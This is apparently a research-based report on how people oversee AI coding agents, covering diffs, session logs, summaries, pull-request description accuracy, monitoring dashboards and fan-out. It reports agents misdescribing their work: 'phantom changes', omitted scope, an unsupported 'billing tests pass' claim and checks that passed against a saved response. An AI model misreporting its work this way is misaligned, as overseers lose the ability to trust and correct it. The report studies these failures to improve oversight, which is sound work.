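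Researchers took clean pairs of commits from open-source projects and moved some of the changed lines into the wrong commit. Eight computer science students each corrected four pairs with D-Diff and four with the widely used code editor Visual Studio Code and a Git extension. The median time was 230 seconds with D-Diff and 530 with Visual Studio Code, and all eight students were faster overall with D-Diff. Visual Studio Code showed one diff at a time, and students using it switched screens an average of 18.6 times per task.

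D-Diff did not make participants significantly more accurate. They did worst when one line mixed two changes, mainly because they failed to notice that it contained both. The gain in speed may be somewhat overstated, because the researchers created the errors by moving whole lines, which is what D-Diff's buttons undo.

The tool works only on two consecutive commits that each change the same single file. Only 30 of the 536 commit pairs Muto and colleagues considered for the experiment met this condition, and the refund run would not. Developers also avoid rewriting history they have already shared, so the person who started the agent has to do the sorting before anyone else sees the work, a burden similar to that of the old edit logs.

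### What would a perfect diff leave out?

Suppose the shop's agent first wrote a version that kept the 30-day limit for existing orders, then dropped it because the order records do not show which policy a customer accepted. Even a perfect diff would not include the dropped version. The lawyer might well ask for that version, and the engineer could spend an afternoon finding out why the agent dropped it.

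Zhang and Sun (2026), in *Knowledge-Based Pull Requests*, describe code as a lossy record of intent. People often begin with an incomplete request, see that the agent has misunderstood it, add a constraint and reject a design or two before they are satisfied. The diff shows only the final code. Zhang and Sun also cite SWE-chat, an analysis of about 6,000 coding sessions, in which only 44% of the code that agents produced ended up in users' commits.

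Attaching the whole session log would preserve the missing material, but Zhang and Sun advise against it because a log is too long to read and may contain passwords, conclusions the agent later dropped, and outside text meant to instruct the next agent. They propose that an outside contributor submit a *knowledge package* instead of code to merge. An agent drafts the package from the log, the diff and the tests. The package describes the need, the expected behavior, the constraints, the evidence, the rejected alternatives and any open questions. The contributor checks it and takes responsibility for its claims. If the project's reviewers accept it, the project's own agent writes the code from scratch, and they review that code separately. This lets reviewers decide whether they want a change before they judge its implementation.

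In the shop, the manager's check would be the most valuable part, because a manager who has to confirm the sentence "The new period also applies to existing orders" may realise that nobody decided this.

Zhang and Sun tried the packages on seven small pull requests that projects had already merged, and scored the results themselves. Both the packages and ordinary summaries conveyed the purpose of all seven. The packages also linked their claims to evidence in all seven and contained enough to rebuild the change in six. The summaries did neither for any of them, but they consisted of a title, a description and a list of files, so they had little chance of providing evidence. Without access to the diff, none of the packages could link their claims to evidence either, so a package supplements the diff rather than replacing it.

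The packages were weakest on constraints, which were vague in every condition. The shop would need this part most, since "Leave existing orders alone" is a constraint. No project maintainers took part in the study. Zhang and Sun don't claim that the method saves work, and they expect it to be too cumbersome for small fixes.

A written description is the more common way to explain a change. *How AI Coding Agents Modify Code* (2026) found that agents' pull request descriptions generally match the code, but even a description that matches can omit a version the agent abandoned.

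### Who has to act, and what if nobody looks?

These displays only help if someone opens them. If nobody does, what happens to the agent's changes depends on how it delivered them. Tam and Greenberg describe how Microsoft Word's tracked changes stay marked until an author accepts or rejects them. Editing software with version history applies changes immediately and keeps the old version so someone can restore it.

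| How the agent delivers a change | Who has to act | If nobody looks |
|---|---|---|
| Tracked suggestion | Someone who wants the change | The suggestion waits for a decision |
| Pull request | Someone who wants the change | The old code keeps running |
| Direct edit with version history | Someone who objects | The new text stands |

The shop's agent mixed these methods. It edited the policy and the templates directly but left its code change for the engineer to merge, so the help desk and the billing system became inconsistent. Edits that depend on each other should take effect together. The agent could have left its template edits as suggestions until the engineer merged the code.

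When an agent edits shared work directly, people can mistake silence for consent. Tam and Greenberg observe that when someone has viewed a change and not objected, this suggests that they accept it. That inference is risky for an agent's edits. Software can record that the lawyer opened the policy on Wednesday, but the lawyer may only have wanted to copy the shop's address. In Canmore, the office examined the plan and formally approved it without seeing the gate.

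Suggestions avoid this, but somebody has to decide on every change. With eleven templates to review, a busy help-desk lead may simply press "accept all". Sabouri and colleagues cite research in which people default to accepting AI output when checking it doesn't seem worth the effort. The suggestions then work like direct edits, except that the record shows the lead approved wording they never read. Suggestions can also leave a known error in place. If the agent suggests correcting a wrong phone number, customers may keep dialling it until somebody accepts the change.

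An agent's edit should wait for review if leaving a bad edit in place for a day would do more harm than delaying a good one by a day. A corrected phone number can go straight in, but a change to the refund clause should wait for the lawyer. Version history can restore the old clause in seconds, but it can't take back replies already sent to customers based on the new wording.

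## How far can an agent's record be shortened before it misleads?

Someone who wants more than a diff can open the session log, but few people have time to read one. Long and colleagues cite writing speeds of 33.9 to 46.8 tokens a second for coding agents, and a reading speed of about 5.3 tokens a second for adults. A token, the unit in which a language model reads and writes text, averages about three-quarters of an English word. The reading speed comes from a review of research that puts silent reading of English non-fiction at 238 words a minute, or just under four words a second.

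### How long would the whole record take to read?

An agent that wrote 40 tokens a second for an hour would produce 144,000 tokens, or about 108,000 words. A person reading 238 words a minute would need more than seven and a half hours to read them. This is an upper bound, because the agent writes at that speed only while the model is generating text.

*TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) collected logs from about 4,300 sessions that 43 developers ran with two coding agents, Claude Code and Codex. In the median step, Claude generated 46.8 tokens a second and Codex 33.9. But the models were generating text for only 41% of the time the agents spent on requests. For most of the rest, the agents were waiting for tools, such as a test run. The agents wrote 186.9 million tokens in 2,783 hours, or about 18.7 tokens a second. An hour of an agent's work therefore produced about 50,000 words,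 which would take three and a half hours to read.

The average session produced about 33,000 words and lasted 1.8 hours, including pauses of up to an hour while the agent waited for a person's next request. Reading all those words would take 2.3 hours, so a developer who tried would fall behind with a single agent.

Much of this text is not prose. The logs contain the models' reasoning only in encrypted form, and this reasoning made up 41% of Codex's output. *Agentic AI Workload Characteristics* (2026) found that tool calls made up 70–98% of what two families of models, Gemma and Qwen, wrote with reasoning switched off. Tool calls often contain code, which is slower to read than prose. Long and colleagues cite an estimate that people read 20–40 lines of code a minute, while agents write 140–200. The logs also include tool results, such as the contents of files, which added about 398 million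 tokens in Zhu and colleagues' data, more than twice what the models wrote.

A single request produced less to read, about 3,600 words on average, which is close to the Anthropic figure of 3,200 quoted earlier. The average request took the agent 4.3 minutes. If the shop's refund run was average, each of the five members would need 15 minutes to read what the agent wrote, not including any tool results.

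People probably wouldn't read an agent's full record. In *I'm Not Reading All of That* (2026), software engineers worked with the coding agent Cline. All of them paid close attention while it planned, but their engagement fell as the task went on. They favoured the quickest checks that the task was complete, and thought harder only when one failed.

### Four ways to shorten a log

Software can group similar entries, filter some out, rank them by importance or rewrite them as prose. The table shows what each method might do to the log of the refund run.

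| Method | What the help-desk lead sees | What the lead loses |
|---|---|---|
| Grouping | "Edited 11 templates" | Differences between the edits |
| Filtering | Edits, but no searches or file reads | The search for "30 days" that missed the twelfth template |
| Ranking | The edits that seem most important | The order of events, and anything too far down the list |
| Rewriting | "Updated all the reply templates" | The entries themselves, and in this case the truth |

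In January 2026 GitHub redesigned Copilot's session logs to group similar tool calls. Readers can still click to expand the file changes. Grouping works well if the calls are alike. But suppose that in one of the eleven templates the agent also deleted a sentence about free returns. A label that only counts edits would hide the deletion. With "10 matching edits, 1 different", which is nearly as short, the lead would know where to look. Software can produce this label by comparing the edits with each other.

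The same redesign made bash commands visible. These are instructions to the computer's operating system, and a single one can change hundreds of files. Running commands was also the most common type of tool call for both agents in Zhu and colleagues' logs, so a filter that removed them would hide a large part of the work. Removing file reads can also mislead, even though they change nothing, because the list of files the agent opened shows that it never saw the twelfth template.

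Ranking needs some measure of importance. If software ranks edits by length, eleven rewritten templates will come above the one line of billing code that affects 900 orders. A language model could judge importance instead. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models do this, using 100 real coding sessions in which the user later objected to something the agent did. Eight models each read the log up to the objection and named the one decision that the user most needed to confirm. The best model scored about 0.52 out of 1 for agreement with the researchers' answer, which was based on the user's objection.

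Three of the models cited at least one correct piece of evidence in an average of 67% of sessions on the shortest third of the logs, but in only 42% on the longest third. Ranking by model is therefore least reliable on the longest logs, which most need shortening.

Grouping, filtering and ranking all show the reader entries from the log, but a model that rewrites the log as prose can also add something that never happened. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) warns that a concise result can hide the point at which the decisive action occurred, and that the system that acted may write the explanation and validation of its own work.

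Long and colleagues' system, ParallelPilot, reduces both risks by keeping three versions of each log: the full list of events, mid-length notes on decisions and progress, and one-line updates. A separate model writes the two shorter versions. This model should be less likely to defend the agent's choices, but it still relies partly on the agent's messages. If the agent reported that it had checked all the templates, the one-line update may repeat that claim. Developers finished more tickets with ParallelPilot but did not feel significantly more in control.

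### How often do agents misdescribe their changes?

The description of a pull request is the agent-written summary that researchers have studied most. Gong, Pinna and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, examined 23,247 pull requests by five agents. They gave each one a score for how well its title and description fitted the code change:

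*s* = 0.3 *s*ₛ + 0.4 *s*_f + 0.3 *s*ₜ

Each part runs from 0 to 1:

- *s*ₛ (scope) measures whether the description is long enough for the amount of code changed.
- *s*_f (file types) measures whether the agent changed the kinds of file that the description mentions, such as tests.
- *s*ₜ (task) measures whether the wording suits the type of task, such as a bug fix.

Gong and colleagues counted a score below 0.61 as a serious mismatch. They chose this threshold because it agreed best with their own reading of 600 pull requests. By this measure, 406 pull requests (1.7%) had a serious mismatch, but the rate varied widely between agents. The table also shows how often projects accepted each agent's work.

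| Agent | Pull requests | Serious mismatch | Accepted, without serious mismatch | Accepted, with serious mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub Copilot | 2,675 | 8.7% | 59.4% | 3.4% |
| Cursor | 682 | 4.5% | 73.3% | 67.7% |
| Claude Code | 220 | 0.9% | 69.3% | 50.0% |
| OpenAI Codex | 16,779 | 0.8% | 87.2% | 62.5% |
| Devin | 2,891 | 0.4% | 58.3% | 45.5% |

The researchers read 974 pull requests and classified the 432 whose descriptions were partly or wholly wrong. The main problem was "phantom changes" (listing changes the agent had not made) in 45.4% of these, understated scope (leaving out significant changes) in 22.0%, and placeholder text in 18.8%. The mix varied by agent, with phantom changes making up 74.0% of Copilot's mismatches and understated scope making up 52.8% of Cursor's.

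Overall, projects accepted 28.3% of the pull requests with serious mismatches and 80.0% of the others. Gong and colleagues suggest that unreliable descriptions undermine trust in agents, though they note that their study can't establish a cause. Most of the gap comes from Copilot, which wrote 234 of the 406 mismatched pull requests and had only eight of those accepted. For the other four agents combined, the rates are about 62% and 82%, which narrows the gap from 52 percentage points to 20. The association between mismatches and acceptance remained after the researchers accounted for the agent, the type of task and the size of the change.

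Pull requests with serious mismatches also took longer to merge, averaging 55.8 hours compared with 16.0. The 55.8-hour average covers only 115 pull requests. The 112 included in the breakdown by agent average about 34 hours, so the other three must have been very slow and account for much of the difference.

Some of the mismatched pull requests may be unfinished drafts. Gong and colleagues advise reviewers to check that the diff isn't empty, and to look for "WIP" (work in progress) in the title or phrases such as "I'm starting to work on it". If an agent describes its plan and then stops, its description lists changes it never made, and nobody will merge the result. This wastes a reviewer's time but is less dangerous than a false claim in work that looks finished, because an empty diff is easy to spot.

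### What the score misses

The score also missed many bad descriptions. Its recall, the share of real mismatches it found, was 0.548, and its precision, the share of its warnings that were right, was 0.742. These figures are consistent with the researchers judging 42 of the 600 descriptions to be misaligned, and the score flagging 23 of them, missing 19 and wrongly flagging eight others. If the same precision and recall held for all 23,247 pull requests, about 550 of them, or 2.4%, would have a serious mismatch. They may not hold, because the researchers chose the 600 to cover the full range of scores, agents and tasks. The strict count also treats partly accurate descriptions as accurate.

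The formula is much more sensitive to false claims than to omissions. A description that scores zero for file types can total at most 0.60, so it is always flagged. One that scores zero for scope because it is far too short can still total 0.70, so understated scope alone never triggers a flag. The shop's agent could write 200 accurate words about the 14-day period, leave out existing orders and still get full marks.

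This probably affects the 22.0% figure for understated scope too. The researchers read 974 pull requests, including 374 chosen because the score had already flagged them, which favours the mismatches the score detects well.

### Why did two other studies find a good match?

*How AI Coding Agents Modify Code* compared pull request descriptions with their diffs by using embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a model produces from texts so that similar meanings get similar lists. The similarity between two lists, usually between 0 and 1, averaged 0.94 for 24,014 pull requests by agents and 0.93 for 5,081 by people, although the descriptions and the code had few words in common.

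*Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment* (Pham and Ghaleb, 2026) sampled 647 pull requests by agents and 571 by people. The agents were better at describing single commits, with a median similarity of 0.72 against 0.68, but slightly worse at summarising whole pull requests, at 0.86 against 0.88. The pull request scores compare the description with the commit messages, not the code, so the two texts will still match if an agent leaves the same information out of both.

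These results are compatible with those of Gong and colleagues, partly because rare failures barely change an average. If 1.7% of descriptions scored half a point lower than the rest, the average would fall by less than 0.01. *How AI Coding Agents Modify Code* also included only merged pull requests, which leaves out most of the bad cases. In Gong and colleagues' data, just 0.6% of the accepted pull requests had a serious mismatch.

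Embeddings are also poor at detecting false statements. "The new limit applies to existing orders" and "The new limit does not apply to existing orders" have opposite meanings, but their embeddings are likely to be close because the sentences share a subject and nearly all their words. Gong and colleagues tried an embedding model on their 600 pull requests and got an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 0.150 out of a possible 1. The model found about 33 of the 42 misaligned descriptions, but it flagged nearly 400 of the 600 to do so. The other two studies used different models, so this result doesn't directly test their measurements. Even so, high similarity is better evidence that a description is about the right code than that it is accurate or complete.

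### Do links to evidence help?

The usual remedy is to link each claim in a summary to its evidence, so that readers can check the claims that matter to them. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) tested this with Magentic-UI, an agent that carries out tasks in a web browser.

In the first study, twelve people used the agent's ordinary log, which lists each step and includes summaries. One task was to work out how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes. Ten of the twelve attempts ended with a wrong answer. In six, the agent had estimated a child's ticket price because it couldn't find the real one, and only three people noticed.

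The second study compared three kinds of summary, all of which linked to screenshots. One was a flowchart of the agent's steps, another was a short text with links on its claims, and the third listed the requirements that a correct answer had to meet and the assumptions the agent had made. Twelve people looked at finished tasks and judged whether the agent's answers were correct.

| Summary | Correct judgments when the agent was wrong | Correct judgments when the agent was right | Average time |
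|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 6.5 minutes |
| Text with linked claims | 52% | 83% | 6.5 minutes |
| Requirements and assumptions | 65% | 100% | 8.7 minutes |

The first column represents only 9, 12 and 15 correct judgments out of 23. Each summary also came with different tasks, which may explain some of the difference. Still, people often made mistakes even though the evidence was one click away. Some gave the evidence itself as a reason to accept a wrong answer. One wrote that the display had "supporting evidence for all the criteria that I can think of". Others didn't open all the screenshots, or accepted an answer because the agent's steps seemed reasonable.

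For the third study, the researchers combined the best features in one interface and compared it with the ordinary log. Twelve new people judged 77% of answers correctly with the new interface and 73% with the ordinary log, not a meaningful difference. They found errors faster with the new interface, in an average of 230 seconds instead of 271. But they were also more confident when they accepted a wrong answer, at 4.8 instead of 3.6 on a scale of 1 to 7.

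Green ticks may have added to this false confidence. The researchers wrote the annotations by hand and based them on the agent's own account, so a requirement still got a tick if the agent had wrongly reported meeting it. Links save time for people who are going to check anyway, but these studies don't support treating a linked summary as verified.

A link is more useful if it leads to something the agent did not write. In the first study, one log recorded three items added to a shopping cart, but the cart contained two. A link from the summary to that log entry would have seemed to confirm the mistake, while a link to the cart would have exposed it. In the shop, "billing tests pass" should link to the output of the test run, which in this case doesn't exist.

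Genuine output can also fail to support a claim. Sun and colleagues describe a research task in which an agent's checks of an outside service passed because they used a saved response, even though the agent had never contacted the service. As with the honest and staged cursors discussed earlier, a reader can ask whether the evidence would have looked different if the claim had been false.

### What happens to omissions?

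If a summary leaves out that the new period covers existing orders, it has no link to that fact. The lawyer could check every claim in the summary, find them all correct and still not learn it.

Gong and colleagues recommend that agent software check descriptions automatically before anyone reviews them. To find both false claims and omissions, the check should look for evidence of every claim and a mention of every change. Suppose the shop's agent writes: "Changed the refund period to 14 days in the policy, the billing code and eleven reply templates. Billing tests pass." If the check covers the session log as well as the diff, it finds no evidence that the billing tests pass. It also finds that the summary mentions all thirteen edits. But the summary leaves out four things that someone in the shop would want to know.

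| Omission | Where someone could find it |
|---|---|
| One template lost its sentence about free returns | The diff |
| The new period covers existing orders | The refund check, in a file the agent didn't edit |
| The twelfth template still promises a refund "within a month" | A comparison of all the templates with those the agent opened |
| The agent wrote and dropped a version that kept 30 days for existing orders | The session log |

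A comparison with the diff can find only the first of these, and only if it covers what changed in each template, not just the number of files. Finding the others requires examining material outside the diff.

Sun and colleagues tested whether language models can find missing information of this kind. They deleted 484 rules from the detailed written specifications of 100 software projects and left the code unchanged. The models had to find behavior in the code that the specifications no longer mentioned. A deleted rule might, for example, cover how to score unanswered questions in a test, a choice that can reverse the ranking of the systems being tested.

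The best model at finding rules missing from the specifications, Kimi K3, got an F1 score of 0.49 when it searched the code files directly. Its score rose to 0.56 when software first sorted the code into conditions, operations and results, and linked the related parts. A model with precision and recall both at 0.56 would find just over half of the missing rules, and 44% of its reports would be wrong. This is only indirect evidence about agents' summaries, which weren't tested. But checking a summary for omissions is much the same task, and these scores are too low for a team to rely on a model alone.

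A more promising approach is to give the summary a fixed set of questions, because a blank answer is easier to notice than a missing sentence. Two people in Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' third study became suspicious when an answer came with few or no assumptions, and worried that the overview was missing details. In the second study, one person preferred the list of requirements because it showed what the agent had been unable to find. For the refund run, the questions could be:

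- Does the change apply to new orders, existing orders or both?
- How many templates mention refunds, and how many did the agent open and edit?
- Which planned steps have no result in the log?
- What did the agent decide that nobody had asked for?

Software can answer the second and third questions from the log and a search of the templates, which would reveal both the missing test run and the unopened template. However, the search can miss templates that use different wording. Searching for "refund" finds twelve templates, but would miss one that says "your money back". The agent has to answer the other two questions itself, so people should treat its answers as claims to check.

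The answers would take perhaps 60 words, less than 2% of an average request's output. Correcting the most important omission would take six: "This also applies to existing orders." Length therefore matters less than whether the summary covers what its readers are about to decide. A one-line update may be enough for the accountant on most days, but a full page about the templates would still mislead the lawyer if it didn't mention existing orders.

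Fixed questions cover only the omissions that someone thought of in advance. A standard form for the Canmore subdivision plan might have asked about roads and drainage but not about gates. To find the rest, a team can choose a few runs at random and compare their summaries with the full logs and diffs. If one summary in ten leaves out something important, and a careful reader would notice it, the team has a 41% chance of finding at least one of these omissions in five comparisons and an 88% chance in twenty. At 15 minutes for each log, plus the time to read the diff, twenty comparisons would take more than five hours, so a team might spread them over a month.

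## How can one person keep track of many agents at once?

Before reading any summary, someone who runs several agents has to decide which one to look at. Robotics researchers faced this problem earlier, when robots began to work alone long enough for one person to direct several. They measure a person's capacity by *fan-out*, the number of robots or agents one person can supervise at once without leaving any waiting.

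### How is fan-out calculated?

*Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments* (Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues, 2005) calculates fan-out (FO) from two average times. *Neglect time* (NT) is how long a robot can work alone before its performance falls below an acceptable level. *Interaction time* (IT) is how long a person must then spend with the robot to restore its best performance.

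FO = NT / IT + 1

Suppose an agent works alone for 12 minutes and then needs 3 minutes of attention. During those 12 minutes, the person can attend to four other agents for 3 minutes each. The "plus one" counts the original agent, so the fan-out is 12/3 + 1 = 5.

Olsen and Wood, in *Fan-out* (2004), use a formula with no "plus one", dividing a robot's *activity time* by its interaction time. Activity time includes any time the robot keeps working while the person is dealing with it, as a car keeps moving while someone steers it. An agent that has asked a question usually stops until it gets an answer, so it is active for only 12 minutes in every 15, and its fan-out is 12/3 = 4. The two results are compatible because the person looks after five agents, of which four are working and one is stopped at any time.

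Five agents would keep the person busy for all 15 minutes. *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (Cummings and Mitchell, 2008) cites studies in which people did significantly worse once they were busy more than 70% of the time. Three agents take up 60% of the person's time and four take up 80%, so three would be safer.

The formula also treats the agents as identical and independent. For a mixed team, Crandall and colleagues check whether each robot's neglect time is long enough for the person to deal with all the others. Suppose the shop has two coding agents like the one above and a third agent that answers customers, which works alone for 4 minutes and needs 1 minute of attention. With their average times, the formula gives a fan-out of five, but even these three agents fail the check because the coding agents need 6 minutes of attention between them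 and the customer agent works alone for only 4 minutes. The person could manage by returning to the customer agent between the two coding agents, but would have to remember to do it.

### Why are the estimates usually too high?

Interacting with a robot takes longer than just giving it a command. Olsen and Wood divide the interaction into four parts: choosing which robot to attend to, recalling its goals and problems, working out what to do, and giving the command. Choosing takes longer with every robot added, so interaction time grows with the size of the team.

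Interaction with AI agents also includes checking their work. By the estimates in the previous section, an average request keeps a coding agent busy for 4.3 minutes and produces work that takes about 15 minutes to read. Someone who read all of it would have a fan-out of 4.3/15 + 1, or about 1.3, and couldn't keep up with a second agent.

Agents that work alone for longer don't necessarily solve this. If an agent runs for an hour and then needs 15 minutes of review, its fan-out is still five. In *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions* (2003), Olsen and Goodrich describe a robot that takes its instructions in formal logic. It might run alone for a long time, but writing the instructions could take the person more time than the robot saves. They also note that a designer can increase neglect time by slowing the robot down. A high fan-out therefore means that one person can handle more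 agents at once, but not always that more work gets done.

People also step in before they have to. Olsen and Wood first measured neglect time by leaving simulated robots alone, and got much longer times than they saw in actual use. Users redirected robots that were heading for a dead end, or gave them short tasks because they didn't trust them with longer ones. In *Fan-Out Revisited*, Perkins, Johnson and colleagues (2025) therefore separate how long a robot can operate by itself from how long a person thinks it can. In their study, the two most common fan-out models gave estimates that were too high, and their new model was more accurate. If the shop's manager believes that the 12-minute agent needs checking every 6 minutes, the simple formula gives 6/3 + 1 = 3 agents.

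### What if nobody notices that an agent needs help?

The simple formula assumes that the person responds immediately. Cummings and Mitchell add waiting time (WT), which includes time in a queue behind other robots and time when the person hasn't realised that a robot needs attention:

FO = NT / (IT + WT) + 1

If the shop's agent waits an average of one minute before each intervention, its fan-out falls from five to 12/(3 + 1) + 1 = 4. If it waits nine minutes, the fan-out is two.

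In a test of the idea, 12 people, most with military or piloting experience, each supervised four simulated drones. The drones flew planned routes by themselves, and the people changed the plans when something unexpected happened. Waiting caused by lost situation awareness averaged 264 seconds, compared with 35 seconds for waiting in a queue. Including both kinds of waiting lowered the estimated fan-out by 36–67%. The 36% drop came from the most automated version, in which the drones armed and fired by themselves unless someone vetoed it within 30 seconds.

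Only three people used each of the four versions, so these percentages are rough. One version is still a useful warning for dashboard designers. Its software highlighted upcoming busy periods and suggested schedule changes, but people kept trying to perfect the schedule and lost track of the drones.

A drone that waits too long for its operator may fly into danger, but an agent that stops to ask a question usually only delays its own work. People can therefore run more agents than their fan-out, the number they can manage at once, if they accept that some will be idle. An agent that has misunderstood its task is more like the drone, because it keeps working and leaves more to undo the longer nobody notices.

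### When should an agent interrupt someone?

A notification can shorten the wait, but handling it takes time, and so does returning to the interrupted task. People also interrupt themselves. Pu, Cai and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 people who use agents every day for *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave*. Eleven switched to other work while an agent was running, and seven mentioned their phones or social media, where they sometimes spent longer than they intended. Ten often watched the agent instead, but this felt like wasted time. One said they missed the end of a run "all the time", even when watching for it.

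One way to make many agents easier to track is to hold their notifications until the person reaches a natural break in their work. *Effects of Intelligent Notification Scheduling* (Iqbal and Bailey, 2007) found that people were less frustrated and reacted faster when notifications came at these breaks than when they came immediately.

The wait for a break may be short. Horvitz, Apacible and Subramani (2005), in *Balancing Awareness and Interruption*, studied *bounded deferral*, which holds an alert until the person is free or a maximum time has passed. They collected 4,803 busy spells, averaging 43 seconds, from 113 Microsoft employees who had set their own rules for what counted as busy. They also compared a week of email for two employees with the busy spells of each. Holding alerts for up to four minutes would have cut the number arriving at busy times from 20 to 4 for one employee and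 from 80 to none for the other.

Some people stay busy for longer. In a separate recording of two employees, the most interruption-sensitive spells averaged 21 seconds for the program manager and 202 seconds for the software developer. Even in the larger group, the spread of durations implies that an alert arriving at a random moment in a busy spell would wait about 53 seconds, because alerts are more likely to arrive during long spells than short ones. That is close to the one-minute delay that lowered the fan-out from five to four, so holding alerts could lower it too.

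Software can decide which alerts justify an interruption by notifying someone only when waiting is expected to do more harm than interrupting. *Attention-Sensitive Alerting* (Horvitz, Jacobs and Hovel, 1999) worked out this rule for email. The expected harm from waiting depends on how much harm each minute of delay does and how soon the person would look without an alert. The expected harm from interrupting depends on what the person is probably doing.

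Suppose the shop's agent had stopped to ask whether the new refund period should cover existing orders. The manager will next look at the agents in about 12 minutes, and each minute of delay is as bad as losing half a minute of the manager's time. Waiting is therefore equivalent to losing 12 × 0.5 = 6 minutes. An interruption would lose the manager 10 minutes if they are concentrating, which has a 75% chance, and 1 minute if they are between tasks, which has a 25% chance. The expected loss from interrupting is 0.75 × 10 + 0.25 × 1 = 7.75 minutes, which is more than 6, so the question should stay on the dashboard without an alert.

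If two other agents need the same answer, each minute of delay might waste 1.5 minutes instead. Waiting then wastes 18 minutes, so the software should notify the manager now.

Grouping questions can also make an alert worthwhile. Suppose a second agent has a question that would lose another 6 minutes if it waited. Neither question justifies an alert by itself, but one alert covering both might lose only 9 minutes, compared with 12 if both waited. *Calm Agent* (2026) warns that grouping requests can delay urgent ones, so software should test each question separately before adding it to a group.

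Choosing the numbers is the difficult part. Horvitz, Jacobs and Hovel estimated urgency from the text of an email, and proposed estimating a person's focus from their calendar, computer activity and the sound in their office. Urgency is somewhat easier to estimate with agents, because software can detect whether an agent has stopped and which other tasks depend on it. The harm from a wrong assumption that the agent never asks about is much harder to estimate.

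### What do false alarms do to later attention?

False alarms use up attention even when people handle them correctly. Wijesoma, Acosta Calderon and colleagues (2010) point out in *On the Redefinition of Fan Out Metric for Human Robot Interactions* that the standard fan-out model omits false alarms. If every real request comes with two false alarms that take a minute each to dismiss, the shop's agent needs 5 minutes of attention instead of 3, and its fan-out falls from 5 to 12/5 + 1 = 3.4.

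False alerts also make it reasonable to ignore the next alert. Suppose a question would lose 18 minutes if it waited, while breaking off to answer it would lose only 7.75. If every alert is real, the manager should break off. If only one alert in three is real, leaving an alert unopened loses an expected 18/3 = 6 minutes, which is less than the interruption would, so the manager does better to leave all alerts, including the real ones, until the next break.

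This calculation shows how a careful person should respond, but real people may do better or worse. Long and colleagues cite a study in which 56% of developers accepted malicious code even though a monitor had warned them about it. They said they hadn't thought much about the warnings. This shows that an accurate alert can fail to prevent a mistake, though it doesn't establish that earlier false alarms were to blame. When software detects only a possible problem with an agent, it could mark the agent on the dashboard without sending a notification.

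### ParallelPilot and the five PILOT practices

In June 2026, Long and colleagues interviewed 14 developers, who used parallel agents for about 45% of their coding, mostly to fill the time while another agent was working. Eight of them usually ran three sessions at once. Each developer's maximum was between three and eight, except for one who had sent small, separate jobs to 20 cloud sessions. The 70% standard also gave three in the example above, but the times in that example were invented, so the match may be a coincidence.

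Long and colleagues identified five practices from the interviews and named them PILOT. They then built ParallelPilot, which supports these practices alongside a developer's existing tools.

| Practice | What developers already did | What ParallelPilot adds |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | Chose a main task to watch and others to check later, and wrote instructions for each | A map of which tasks depend on others, and a schedule the developer can edit |
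| Isolating | Split up the work so that agents wouldn't change the same files | Warnings about shared files, and a separate copy of the repository for each agent |
| Logging | Kept notes on decisions and results | Automatic records at three lengths |
| Observing | Arranged windows so that they could see every session at a glance | One screen with a card for each task |
| Triaging | Looked for spinners that had stopped, and sometimes found an agent that had been waiting for an answer | A blinking card when an agent is inactive, hits an error or asks a question |

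The interface consists of a planning screen for planning and isolating, a run-logger for logging, and a dashboard for observing and triaging. The dashboard updates about every 2.5 seconds, and a language model reads the logs to find agents that need attention. The developer can click an agent's card to go to its window and answer it.

### What changed for the developers who used it?

Sixteen other developers tested ParallelPilot in August 2026. Most were fairly new to running agents in parallel. Each had 20 minutes to work on a dating app and 20 for a shopping app, using ParallelPilot for one and only GitHub Copilot for the other. Each project had six tickets, or small programming jobs. Half the developers used ParallelPilot first. Here are the averages, with ratings from 1 to 7.

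| Measure | Copilot only | With ParallelPilot |
|---|---|---|
| Tickets completed | 4.19 | 5.69 |
| Tickets per minute | 0.272 | 0.445 |
| Most agents running at once | 2.31 | 3.25 |
| Effort of tracking the agents | 4.63 | 2.75 |
| Noticing when agents finished or needed help | 3.63 | 6.19 |
| Feeling in control | 3.94 | 4.31 |
| Success in redirecting agents | 3.94 | 4.13 |

Tickets per minute rose by 63%, and 14 of the 16 developers preferred ParallelPilot to their current setup. Control and success at redirecting agents rose slightly, but the changes were not statistically significant. Four developers found the agents' output easier to verify with ParallelPilot, three found it easier without, and nine saw no difference.

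The 63% gain covers only producing code, because nobody had to review or merge the results. The researchers checked that the agents had made the reported changes, but did not measure how well the developers verified them. At these rates, a ticket took about 3.7 minutes with Copilot alone and 2.2 with ParallelPilot. If reviewing each ticket took another three minutes with either tool, the gain would shrink to about 27%.

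The dashboard may not be the main reason for the improvement. Developers whose ratings for planning and coordination improved most also tended to have the largest gains in tickets per minute. Improvements in monitoring correlated with *feeling* more efficient, but not significantly with completed work. This is only weak evidence, because the correlations come from 16 people and the study tested all three parts of ParallelPilot together. Six of the eight developers who used ParallelPilot first said they applied what they had learned from it when they later worked without it, which probably made the difference between the two conditions look smaller.

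Better awareness didn't give people more control. A blinking card shows that an agent has stopped, but the developer still has to understand the code to know what to tell it. In Endsley's terms, the dashboard helped developers perceive a problem more than understand it. Some developers also felt less familiar with the work. Two said that switching between sessions in their usual setup had refreshed their memory of what each agent was doing. With ParallelPilot, one described "giving up my internal representation" and another was less inclined to ask follow-up questions or inspect the work closely.

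A dashboard's time savings could be lost if the person has to catch up on what each agent has been doing. Suppose the dashboard removes the one-minute delay before each intervention, but the person then needs an extra minute to catch up. Interaction time rises from three minutes to four, and under the fan-out formula the fan-out stays at four. Long and colleagues did not measure this catch-up time, and their 20-minute sessions were too short for people to forget much.

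Pu, Cai and colleagues tried a different use for the waiting time. Their system, Sidecar, is a chat panel beside a single agent. The panel lists decisions the agent has made and ideas worth exploring. In a 16-person study, participants felt less distracted with Sidecar than without it, and noticed gaps in their own instructions. They also reported a higher mental workload, partly from working out how the suggestions related to the task. For a job like the refund policy, where catching an unnoticed decision matters more than speed, reviewing these lists may be a better use of the manager's 12 minutes than starting another agent.

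### How does GitHub's mission control compare?

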